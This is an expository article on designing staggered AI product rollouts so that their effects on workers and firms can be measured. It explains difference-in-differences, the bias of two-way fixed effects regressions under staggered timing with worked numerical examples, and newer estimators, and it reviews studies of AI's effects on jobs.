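# Designing staggered AI rollouts so that their effects on workers and firms can be measured

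## What a staggered rollout is and when it can reveal an effect

A staggered rollout is a release in which different groups get a product at different dates and keep it from then on. Software companies often release products this way, mostly for reasons unrelated to research. Server capacity may be limited, one country's regulator may take longer than another's, or the company may want to find bugs with a few thousand users before releasing the product to a few million. Employers also stagger access when they buy an AI assistant for one department and extend it to the others over the following year. A unit is a worker, team, firm or region that either gets access or goes without it, and a cohort is the group of units that get access in the same period.

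During a staggered rollout, some units can use the product while similar units can't yet. If output, hiring or pay changes differently in the two groups during that time, the product may be the cause. Whether it is depends on why the early units came first, what everyone knew beforehand, and whether the release also affected the units still waiting.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose a customer support office gives its workers an AI assistant in April, and by September they resolve more requests per week than they did in March. The assistant's effect is the difference between the number of requests they resolved per week in September and the number they would have resolved that month without it, not the rise since March.

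Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes. Let $Y_{i,t}(1)$ be the outcome of unit $i$ in period $t$ if the unit gets access, and $Y_{i,t}(0)$ its outcome in that period if it doesn't. The effect on the unit is the first minus the second. But a unit either gets access or it doesn't, so one of the two never happens. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for working around it. Better record-keeping doesn't help, because even a log of every keystroke in an office with the assistant doesn't include what would have happened there without it.

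Researchers therefore give up on the effect for any single unit and aim for an average. With two periods, and with $D_i = 1$ marking the units that get access between them, the usual target is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{i,2}(1) - Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i = 1\,],$$

the average effect, in the second period, on the units that got access. The data supply the first term. The second has to come from somewhere else, which in practice means from units without access plus some assumptions about how the two groups relate. If the design and the assumptions together pin down $\tau$, so that more data would converge on it, they identify the effect. Without identification, more data only produces a more precise wrong number.

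### Two offices, two months

Suppose the company has a second support office, which gets the assistant in October. Weekly requests resolved per worker look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office (access in April) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Late office (access in October) | 40 | 45 | +5 |

Someone who looks only at the early office will attribute its entire increase of 12 requests to the assistant, though other changes between March and September, such as a simpler billing system or an easier mix of requests, may have contributed. Comparing the two offices only in September would attribute the full gap of 17 requests to the assistant, even though the early office was already 10 ahead before the assistant arrived.

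Difference-in-differences (DiD) subtracts the late office's change from the early office's change, which gives 12 − 5 = 7. Because the late office gained 5, DiD predicts that the early office would have gone from 50 to 55 without the assistant, and it counts only the part above 55 as the assistant's effect. The 10-request head start cancels out. The method is popular because the offices don't have to be alike, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

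### What has to hold for the 7 to be right

That last condition is the parallel trends assumption: without access, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Write $\Delta_i = Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0)$ for the change that unit $i$ would have gone through without access. In symbols, the assumption is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid D_i = 1] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid D_i = 0].$$

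Roth and colleagues describe a simple model in which this assumption holds. Each unit's outcome without access is a constant of its own, plus a shock common to everyone in that period, plus noise unrelated to who gets access. Under this model, giving the assistant to the best office first does not bias the estimate, because being the best is part of that office's constant. Giving it first to an office full of new trainees does, because trainees improve quickly anyway. If the early office would have gained 8 requests without the assistant, the true effect is 4, not the estimated 7. No one can check the assumption directly, because no one observes how the early office would have done in September without the assistant. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier months, but Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often miss real differences.

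The second assumption is that units don't change their behaviour before access because they expect it:

$$Y_{i,1}(0) = Y_{i,1}(1) \quad \text{for all units with } D_i = 1.$$

Say the early office spent part of March in training sessions for the assistant and resolved 50 requests per worker when it would otherwise have resolved 52. The baseline is then 2 requests too low, so the estimated effect is 2 too high and the true effect is 5. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) notes that when investigators worry about anticipation, their concern is the decision to introduce a treatment rather than the treatment itself. This matters a lot for software, because an employer that signs a contract in January for access in April can stop replacing leavers in February. The baseline should then be measured before the announcement, not just before the first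 login.

The third assumption hides in the notation. Writing $Y_{i,t}(1)$ and $Y_{i,t}(0)$ presumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own access:

$$Y_{i,t}(D_1, \ldots, D_N) = Y_{i,t}(D_i).$$

A spillover occurs when one unit's access changes another's outcome. For example, workers in the early office might email their best AI-written replies to colleagues in the late office. The late office then resolves 45 requests in September instead of 42. Without the emails, its increase would have been 2, so the early office would have reached only 52 without AI, and the true effect is 10.

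All three failures fit in one line. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) uses $\delta$ for the gap between the two groups' trends in the absence of treatment, so that parallel trends means $\delta = 0$. Let $a$ be the effect of the coming access on the early group before it arrives, and $s$ the spillover onto the comparison group afterwards. A little algebra gives

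$$\text{DiD} = \tau + \delta - a - s.$$

The three cases above are $4 + 3$, $5 - (-2)$ and $10 - 3$, which all equal 7. Because the four averages in the table are the same in each case, distinguishing between them requires knowing how the rollout happened.

More start dates help with some of this. Roth and colleagues write $G_i$ for the first period in which unit $i$ has access, with $G_i = \infty$ for a unit that never gets it. If one cohort starts in April, another in July and a third in October, the April cohort can be compared with everyone still waiting, and then the July cohort with those waiting for October. A rival explanation such as a recession could produce the whole pattern only if it affected each cohort at its own start date. Once the last cohort starts, no units without access remain for comparison unless the company keeps a holdout, a group that doesn't get access before the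 study ends.

### Access is not adoption

So far the units have only had access to the product, meaning that they can use it. Adoption means that they do use it or buy it. A company controls access to its own product, but it can't make anyone use it or stop people on its waiting list from using a competitor's.

The second problem is large because many workers use chatbots without their employer's involvement. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Where the employer did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. So an employer that introduces a chatbot is often raising use from a substantial base, and a comparison of early and late departments would measure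 the effect of the extra use. It is also unclear what counts as use. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, asks whether a firm has adopted AI if someone there tried it once, if 1% of staff use it, or if they have only the free version.

Comparing workers by use instead of access can make existing pay differences look like an effect of AI, because workers choose whether to adopt it. In Danish data, chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than similar non-users without encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But when Humlum and Vestergaard traced the same people's earnings back in time, they found that the whole premium predated chatbots. Their difference-in-differences estimates since ChatGPT's launch center on zero and rule out average effects above 2%.

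An analysis by access avoids that choice, but it measures only the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it, whether or not they used the product. If only half the early office ever opened the assistant, 7 is still the effect of giving that office access, but it isn't the effect on a person who used the assistant.

### Why the existing evidence on jobs conflicts

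Researchers know a fair amount about how AI affects work on individual tasks, because they can run experiments in which they decide who gets access. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. Less is known about hiring. Most studies of it give each occupation an exposure score, which rates how far language models could do or speed up its tasks, and then track employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The scores don't measure access or adoption, and the studies' findings on entry-level jobs conflict.

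The best-known of them is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest, which leaves the exposed group 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. Older workers show no comparable gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, answer in *Looking for the Ladder* that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March–April 2022, months before ChatGPT and just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. They add that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age band mechanically, since its members keep turning 26 and nobody replaces them. In their example, a one-year freeze at every level of seniority cuts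 the 22–25 group by 25% and leaves the older groups level. This is a parallel trends objection, and a good one for 2022 and 2023. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they controlled for each firm's overall employment changes. Interest rates do much less to explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations also halves, from 18 points to 9, when the researchers control for the share of college graduates, and national survey data for 2022–2024 show a gap of about 2 points where the payroll sample shows 13. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal.

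Humlum and Vestergaard instead compare workplaces within exposed occupations, setting those that encourage chatbots against those that don't. Young workers' employment has also fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, but it fell no faster at the workplaces that encourage chatbots. The estimates rule out effects above 2% on total hours and above a third of a percentage point on the share of early-career staff. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then hire fewer juniors, but weaker evidence that AI has no effect. The data stop in December 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI agents. The comparison would also miss any hiring cuts by firms that expect to adopt AI but haven't yet, and any market-wide change that affects both kinds of workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both gaps and argue from several further checks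 that the market-wide effect is small. More recent data haven't settled the question either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' relative unemployment in the summer of 2026.

More payroll data won't settle this, because ChatGPT opened to the public almost all at once, leaving no comparable group of American firms without access in 2023. Exposure and adoption did vary afterwards, but exposure is correlated with education and pandemic-era booms, and firms chose for themselves whether to adopt. Chandar, who co-wrote the *Canaries* study, has suggested that an AI company could offer subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms, ideally from the early days of the technology, and continue the experiment for months or years.

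His proposal, a randomized encouragement, is one of three ways to build the comparison into a release. Any firm may buy the product, but a randomly chosen group gets a discount, a training course or a reminder, and researchers compare that group with the rest. If the encouragement leads few additional firms to buy, the two groups use AI about equally and the comparison reveals almost nothing about AI's effects. A company that hasn't yet opened its product to everyone can instead divide its customers into cohorts and randomize their start dates. Parallel trends then hold on average by construction, though early news and spillovers can still distort the result. The third way is to release by region or subscription tier, as companies often do already. Because the order isn't random, researchers have to defend the assumption of parallel trends, but whole regions can differ in access, and hiring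 and pay can respond across an entire local labor market.

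## Why the standard regression fails when access is staggered

The two-office example needed only subtraction, because it had two groups and two dates. A real release may have ten cohorts and three years of monthly data, and the people studying it usually want one number. For decades economists got that number from the two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

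$D_{i,t}$ is 1 if unit $i$ has access in period $t$ and 0 otherwise. The other terms follow the simple model behind parallel trends, where $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each unit, $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each period, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is noise. Researchers interpret $\beta$ as the effect of access.

TWFE returns 7 on the four numbers from the two offices, as DiD does, and economists assumed that it would keep working with more cohorts. According to *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), researchers generally believed until about five years ago that $\beta$ converges to the average effect on the treated units. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, found a regression of this kind in 20% of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and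 2012.

When access is staggered, the standard two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression often fails to recover the average effect of access. It can return zero or a negative number even when access helped every unit in every period. This can happen even if parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillovers all hold, so randomizing the start dates doesn't prevent it.

### A rollout that helps everyone and an estimate of zero

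A simple example has two cohorts of equal size, Early and Late, and three periods. Early gets access in period 2 and Late in period 3. Access raises a cohort's output by 1 in its first period with the product and by 3 in its second, because people learn to use it. Nothing else changes and there is no noise.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

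Three cells contain an effect (1, 3 and 1), and their average is 5/3. TWFE returns exactly 0.

TWFE gives 0 because it equally weights two DiD comparisons, each made when one cohort gains access and the other's status stays the same. Between periods 1 and 2, Early gains access while Late is still waiting, and DiD gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = +1, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, Late gains access while Early already has it, and DiD gives (1 − 0) − (3 − 1) = −1.

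The −1 comes from an already-treated comparison, in which a cohort that already has access is the control group for a cohort that is just getting it. Early's output rose by 2 between periods 2 and 3 because its workers were getting better with the product. The subtraction removes that 2 as if it were a trend that Late would have followed anyway. The regression uses Early as a control because its $D$ is 1 in both periods. If access had one constant effect, Early's change would be only the time trend, and using it would make the estimate more precise. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls these "forbidden comparisons" because they are valid only if the effect is constant.

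The other derivation goes through the regression itself. To isolate the effect of access, TWFE first predicts each cohort's access in each period from the unit and period constants, and then uses only the part that it failed to predict. In a balanced table the prediction is the cohort's average access plus the period's average access minus the overall average. Early has access in 2/3 of the periods, everyone has access in period 3, and the overall average is 1/2, so the prediction for Early in period 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. Nobody can have more than full access, so the unpredicted part is 1 − 7/6 = −1/6. Dividing the unpredicted parts by their sum over the three cells with access gives the weights:

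| Cell | Effect | Predicted access | Unpredicted part | Weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, period 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Early, period 3 | 3 | 7/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 | −3/2 |
| Late, period 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last column sums to 0 again. A proper average would weight each cell by 1/3, but TWFE subtracts half of the effect on the workers who have had the product longest. If the second-period effect were 4 instead of 3, the estimate would be 1 − 2 + 1/2 = −1/2, and someone reading the regression results would conclude that the product reduces output.

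### How often the bad comparisons matter

The example illustrates a general result that Goodman-Bacon (2018) proved in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*. The TWFE estimate is always a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period DiD estimates in the data. With $K$ cohorts and a holdout there are $K^2$ of these, so a release in four waves has 16. Four compare a cohort with the holdout, six compare a cohort with one that is still waiting, and six compare a cohort with one that already has access.

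The weights depend on cohort sizes and on timing. Let $n_k$ be cohort $k$'s share of the units and $\bar D_k$ the share of periods in which it has access. For an earlier cohort $k$ and a later cohort $\ell$, the pair's total weight is proportional to

$$n_k n_\ell(\bar D_k - \bar D_\ell)\big(1 - (\bar D_k - \bar D_\ell)\big),$$

and within the pair, the share going to the already-treated comparison is

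$$\frac{\bar D_\ell}{1 - (\bar D_k - \bar D_\ell)}.$$

For Early and Late this is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so the two comparisons counted equally. The already-treated comparison's share rises the longer researchers collect data after the last cohort starts. If the example had a fourth period, with the effect levelling off at 3, that comparison would get 2/3 of the weight. The estimate would rise to 1/3, but the true average would rise to 11/5, so the error would be larger.

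The bias is even larger when the effect grows steadily. Goodman-Bacon shows that if the effect grows by a fixed amount $\phi$ every period, and Early has as many periods without access as Late has with it, TWFE returns $\phi/2$, however large the effects become. Suppose that each month with an AI assistant adds one more resolved request per week to a worker's output. Over 24 months, Early starts in month 7 and Late in month 19. By the end, the early workers resolve 18 extra requests a week. The average effect over all the months with access is 8 extra requests a week, but TWFE returns 0.5.

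Real data are usually less extreme, partly because they often include units that never get the treatment. Goodman-Bacon reran a study of US states that introduced unilateral divorce. The TWFE estimate is about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms is closer to 5 fewer. The two differ because the effect varied strongly over time and more than a third of the variation behind the TWFE estimate came from differences in when states reformed. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) includes a minimum-wage analysis in which about 20% of the weight falls on comparisons with already-treated states. These average −0.006, while the comparisons with untreated states average +0.006. The paper notes that the two sets cover different cohorts and lengths of exposure, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of the bias.

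De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's theorem generalizes the weights in the table above. Under parallel trends, TWFE estimates a weighted sum of the effects in all cells with access. The weights sum to one, but some may be negative. Negative weights are most likely for cohorts that have had access for many periods, and for periods in which most cohorts have access. In a product release, those cells contain the long-run effects on the first customers, which are often what people most want to know.

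Researchers can calculate the theorem's weights without outcome data, because the weights depend only on who had access when. In the data from a 2011 study of newspapers and elections by Gentzkow and colleagues, 40% of the weights were negative. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) found negative weights on about 26% of the treated country-years in data on the abolition of primary school fees. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille recommend dividing the absolute value of the estimate by the standard deviation of the weights. The result is the smallest spread of effects across cells at which the true average effect could be zero or have the opposite sign from the estimate. If this number is close to zero, even modest differences in effects between cohorts or periods could have reversed the sign.

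A holdout helps only partly. If the example gains a third cohort of the same size that never gets access, the weights on the three cells become 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and TWFE returns 1. No weight is negative, but the estimate ignores the second-period effect and still falls short of 5/3. Borusyak and colleagues derived the exact condition for avoiding negative weights in complete data, and they warn that the weights can be very unequal even when it holds. There must be at least as many holdout observations before the first cohort starts as there are observations, from that date on, of other units still waiting. In the example both numbers are 1.

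### Event studies can show trends that never happened

An obvious repair is to stop forcing the effect to be a single number. An event study replaces $\beta D_{i,t}$ with a separate coefficient for each period relative to the start of access:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{\ell \neq -1} \mu_\ell \, \mathbf{1}\{t - G_i = \ell\} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

As before, $G_i$ is the period in which unit $i$ first gets access, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Researchers read the coefficients for $\ell \geq 0$ as the effect in each period from first access onward. They use those for $\ell < -1$ to test for parallel trends, since these coefficients should be near zero if the cohorts' outcomes moved together before access.

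An event study repairs the original example, recovering the effects of 1 and 3, because both cohorts follow the same path of effects. Abraham and Sun (2018) show in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that when the paths differ, each coefficient picks up effects from other periods as well as its own. The weights on each of those other periods sum to zero across cohorts, so the contamination cancels if every cohort has the same effect at that distance from its start date. Otherwise some of it stays in the estimate.

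A small change to the example shows this. The holdout stays, but Late now receives a better version of the product, so its first-period effect is 2 instead of 1. Outcomes are 0, 1, 3 for Early, 0, 0, 2 for Late and 0, 0, 0 for the holdout. The event study estimates 1.5 for the first period of access, which is a reasonable average of 1 and 2, and 3.1 for the second, where the true effect is 3. It also estimates an effect of −0.4 two periods before access. No cohort's outcome changed before it got access, but the plot shows output rising towards the start date, which might lead a careful researcher to discard a sound rollout.

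Abraham and Sun found the same thing in 1,000 simulated data sets with positive, growing effects and no change before treatment. The estimated coefficient for the period just before treatment was usually negative. They chose an extreme case on purpose, but they also found serious errors when they applied the conventional event study to survey data on 2,813 older Americans who had been in hospital. Its estimates suggested that going to hospital lowers people's out-of-pocket medical spending and raises their earnings, although neither estimate was statistically significant. An estimator that keeps the cohorts apart gave the expected signs, with higher spending and lower earnings.

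Borusyak and colleagues proved that a full set of event-study coefficients isn't identified without a holdout, when every unit eventually gets access. Adding a straight line to the coefficients leaves the fit unchanged, because the unit and period constants can absorb it. Statistical packages may deal with this by dropping an arbitrary indicator, and the slope of the plot then depends on which one they drop.

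Some trends before access are real. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 large firms. Their conventional event study, centered on the month each firm adopted Copilot, found that hiring of technical staff was already slowing before adoption. In the raw hiring rates, the eventual adopters had a bigger boom in 2021 and a sharper fall in 2022 than the other firms, so at least part of that slowdown was real.

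### When TWFE is safe, and why AI products are a bad case

TWFE works if all the treated cohorts start on the same date and a holdout never starts. No already-treated group then serves as a comparison, and the estimate is the average effect over the periods after the start, even if the effect grows. A company that can use one start date and a holdout therefore avoids the problem. TWFE also works if the effect is the same for everyone and never changes. If the effect differs between cohorts but stays constant over time, all the weights are positive, but TWFE gives more weight to cohorts that start near the middle of the data period, so the result may differ from the plain average. Goodman-Bacon (2021) states in the published version of the decomposition paper that a causal reading needs both parallel trends and effects that are constant over time.

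AI products are unlikely to meet that condition. People learn to use them over time, and Abraham and Sun give learning as a standard reason for effects to change. Adoption also spreads slowly after access arrives, so the effect of access would grow even if the effect of use stayed the same. Raymond and Dillon studied firms with scheduled GitHub contract reviews, which are a convenient time to buy Copilot. They compared firms that had already had their review with firms still waiting for theirs. The review raised the probability of adoption by 8.6 percentage points after six months and by 19.3 after twelve.

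The product changes too. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. Cursor's agent, which can edit files and run commands on its own, arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025. A project that adopted in September 2024 and one that adopted in March 2025 therefore started with quite different tools, which is the situation that produced the −0.4 above. The main results held up when He and colleagues analysed the cohorts before and after those dates separately, but a release that lasts two or three years would span much bigger changes.

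Effects can also shrink over time, in which case TWFE overstates the average effect. He et al. found that projects added three to five times as many lines of code in their first month with Cursor, but that the gain disappeared after two months. If the effect in the example is instead 3 in the first period and 1 in the second, the average is 7/3, but TWFE returns 3 − 1/2 + 3/2 = 4, which is larger than the effect on any group in any period. Borusyak et al. found this problem in data on US tax rebates, which raised household spending mainly in the first month. The conventional regression put a large weight on the first week and negative weights on some later weeks, and their own estimates of the spending were about half as large as the standard figures.

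The direction of the error therefore depends on how the effect develops, which is what researchers studying an AI rollout want to measure. For their main results, Raymond and Dillon, like He and colleagues, used an estimator from Borusyak and colleagues instead of TWFE. This estimator never uses units that already have access as controls.

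## Estimators that allow effects to differ across cohorts and over time

Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess built one of four estimators that researchers now commonly use for staggered access. With all four, unlike with TWFE, the researcher first decides which average effect to estimate. The estimator then measures many separate effects, using only units without access as controls, and averages them with weights that the researcher can see and choose. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call this approach forward engineering in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners. The four estimators differ in which units without access they use as controls, how they measure the baseline, and which average they report.

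### One effect for each cohort and period

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start with a separate effect for every combination of cohort and period. Let $Y_{i,t}(g)$ be the outcome of unit $i$ in period $t$ if its access starts in period $g$, and $Y_{i,t}(\infty)$ its outcome if it never gets access. The group-time effect is

$$ATT(g,t) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{i,t}(g) - Y_{i,t}(\infty) \mid G_i = g\,],$$

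the average effect in period $t$ on the cohort that started in period $g$. (ATT is short for "average treatment effect on the treated".) Under parallel trends and no anticipation, a simple DiD estimates it:

$$\widehat{ATT}(g,t) = (\bar Y_{g,t} - \bar Y_{g,g-1}) - (\bar Y_{C,t} - \bar Y_{C,g-1}).$$

$\bar Y_{g,t}$ is the average outcome of cohort $g$ in period $t$, and $C$ is the control group. The baseline is period $g-1$, the last one before the cohort got access, even if $t$ is two years later. The control group can be the holdout alone or every unit that still lacks access in period $t$. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point out in a survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), that the larger group may give more precise estimates. Using the larger group also requires parallel trends to hold for the later cohorts as well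 as the holdout.

The researcher then averages the group-time effects. Weighting them by cohort size gives one overall number. To see how the effect develops, the researcher averages across cohorts at the same distance $\ell$ from the start of access:

$$\theta(\ell) = \sum_g s_{g,\ell}\, ATT(g, g+\ell),$$

where $s_{g,\ell}$ is cohort $g$'s share of the units in the data $\ell$ periods after they started. Callaway and Sant'Anna also propose averaging by cohort, for cases where the units that gain most start first, and by calendar period.

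In the earlier example, Early's output goes 0, 1, 3 and Late's goes 0, 0, 1. Late still lacks access in period 2, so $ATT(2,2) = (1-0) - (0-0) = 1$, which is correct. Neither group's effect in period 3 can be estimated, because no group without access remains to serve as a control. The data identify only one of the three effects, and no choice of weights can recover their true average of 5/3.

Now add the third cohort, a holdout whose output stays at 0, 0, 0. All three effects are now available:

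- $ATT(2,2) = (1-0) - (0-0) = 1$
- $ATT(2,3) = (3-0) - (0-0) = 3$
- $ATT(3,3) = (1-0) - (0-0) = 1$

Their average is 5/3.

### A rollout that reaches everyone loses its later effects

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to one cohort in January, one in April, one in July and one in October, and collects data until the end of the following year. From October on, every worker has access, so no comparison group remains. The data identify nine monthly effects for the January cohort, six for the April cohort, three for the July cohort and none for the October cohort, or 18 of 78 in total. The other 60 fall in the last fifteen months of data and include every effect after a worker's ninth month with access. If the company kept a holdout group without access throughout, the data would identify all 78.

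The holdout has to be reasonably large, because it is the only control group after the last wave. If outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, the variance of each estimate is proportional to $1/n_g + 1/n_C$, where $n_g$ is the size of the cohort and $n_C$ the size of the control group. If the holdout is a quarter the size of the cohort, standard errors are about 58% larger than if the two are the same size.

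People who have access to a product but never use it aren't a holdout, because they chose not to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that offered its developers AI coding tools without limits on seats or usage. The estimates use 451 developers who adopted the tools and 113 who never did, and the 113 help to show how output would have changed without the tools. But early adopters' output was already nearly two standard deviations above everyone else's before they adopted, so the groups clearly differed. The study therefore compares changes in output rather than levels, and He, Agarwal and colleagues say they can't determine the exact size of the effect.

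### An event study that keeps cohorts apart

Abraham and Sun, whose estimator most papers call Sun–Abraham after the order of names in the published version, repaired the event study. Their regression has a separate coefficient for each cohort at each distance from its start date:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_g \sum_{\ell \neq -1} \delta_{g,\ell}\, \mathbf{1}\{G_i = g\}\,\mathbf{1}\{t - g = \ell\} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

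The holdout has no $\delta$ coefficients, so it serves as the control group. If there is no holdout, the last cohort serves as the control group instead, and the researcher drops every period from that cohort's start date onwards. The second step averages the coefficients across cohorts with the same shares as before, $\mu_\ell = \sum_g s_{g,\ell}\,\delta_{g,\ell}$. The estimator is called "interaction-weighted" because it interacts cohort with time and then weights the resulting coefficients.

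In the earlier case where Late received a better version of the product, Early's coefficients are 1 in the first period of access and 3 in the second. Late's are 2 in the first period of access and 0 two periods before access. The averages are 1.5 for the first period, 3 for the second and 0 before access, so the false trend in the conventional event study disappears.

The plot can still mislead because its points cover different cohorts. It rises from 1.5 to 3, but the first point averages both cohorts and the second comes from Early alone, whose own effect rose from 1 to 3. Later points on such a plot always come from the earliest cohorts, so if the product improves quickly, the plot can show a slope that no cohort experienced. Plotting only cohorts observed for the whole window, or plotting each cohort separately, avoids this problem.

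### Comparing units only when they switch

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille look at units in the period in which their access changes. With staggered access, the units that start in period $t$ are that period's switchers, and the control group is all units still without access in $t$:

$$DID_t = \overline{\Delta Y}_{\text{switchers},\,t} - \overline{\Delta Y}_{\text{still waiting},\,t}, \qquad DID_M = \sum_t \frac{N_t}{N_S}\, DID_t$$

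$\overline{\Delta Y}$ is the average change from period $t-1$ to period $t$, $N_t$ is the number of switchers in period $t$, and $N_S$ is the total number of switchers. In this setting, $DID_M$ equals Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate for the first period of access if both use the same controls. In the example with a holdout, $DID_M$ compares Early with Late and the holdout in period 2, compares Late with the holdout in period 3, and returns 1. It does not use the effect of 3 in Early's second period of access. This is fine for a product that works immediately, but it will understate the gain from one that people need months to learn.

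*Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) estimates effects $\ell$ periods after a unit's first switch and compares switchers only with units that began with the same treatment. If a firm moves from a basic AI subscription to a premium one, its controls should be firms still on the basic plan, not firms with no subscription.

### Predicting what would have happened

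The estimator of Borusyak and colleagues works by imputation, which means filling in missing data with predictions. It has three steps. The researcher fits the simple model with unit and period constants using only observations without access:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{i,t} \quad \text{for } t < G_i$$

The fitted constants then predict what each unit's outcome would have been in each period with access, and subtracting the prediction from the actual outcome gives an effect for that unit and period:

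$$\hat\tau_{i,t} = Y_{i,t} - \hat\alpha_i - \hat\lambda_t \quad \text{for } t \geq G_i$$

Finally, the researcher averages the $\hat\tau_{i,t}$, because individual estimates are too noisy to be useful alone, with any weights that suit the question. The controls are all observations without access, including those from the months before a unit got access.

Without a holdout, every group in the example has access in period 3, so $\hat\lambda_3$ cannot be computed and imputation recovers only Early's first effect. With the holdout, all the constants are zero and the effects are 1, 3 and 1. A holdout is therefore just as necessary for imputation, though the reason looks different.

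### Stacking the comparisons

Stacked regression is a simpler fix. For each cohort, the researcher builds a small data set containing that cohort and only units that have no access at any point in a chosen window around the start date. The researcher then stacks the data sets and runs one TWFE regression on them, with separate unit and period constants for each data set. Because each data set has one start date and its controls have no access during the window, already-treated units never serve as controls. A unit may appear several times, so the standard errors have to account for that. The main drawback is that the regression still determines how much weight each cohort gets. Suppose Early, Late and the holdout have 100 workers each and the window is one period before and one after the start. Early's data set has 200 controls and Late's has 100, so Early gets 57% of the weight although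 the cohorts are equally large. If the first-period effects are 1 for Early and 2 for Late, the stacked estimate is 1.43 instead of the 1.5 that equal weights would give.

The table compares the methods on the original example with a holdout, where Early's effects are 1 and 3 and Late's is 1.

| Method | Control group | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-time effects | Holdout, or all units still waiting | Last period before access | 1, 3 and 1 (average 5/3) |
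| Interaction-weighted event study | Holdout, or else the last cohort | Last period before access | 1 in the first period, 3 in the second |
| Switchers ($DID_M$) | All units still waiting | Previous period | 1, first period only |
| Imputation | All observations without access | All periods before access | 1, 3 and 1 (average 5/3) |
| Stacked regression | Units without access throughout the window | Periods before access in the window | 1 with a one-period window |

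### Precision, and how often the choice matters

Imputation uses every month before access as its baseline, while group-time effects use one. Suppose that a company has twelve months of data before access and that the noise in each month is independent. The variance of a cohort's measured change is then 2 times the monthly noise variance with a single baseline month, compared with 1 + 1/12 times with the twelve-month average, so the standard error is about 36% larger with the single month. If shocks persist, so that a good month tends to be followed by another, the last month before access is more informative than the average, and imputation can lose its advantage. The heterogeneity-robust estimators are efficient only when errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, as *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* notes.

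The long baseline needs a stronger assumption, because the groups must have moved in parallel for all twelve months instead of only from the last one onwards. If the early office reorganised eight months before access and permanently improved, imputation includes the old, lower level in the baseline and overstates the effect. A short disturbance just before access causes a larger error with the one-month baseline. If training sessions lower the early office's March figure by 2 requests per worker, the estimate is off by 2 with a March baseline and by about 0.17 with a twelve-month baseline.

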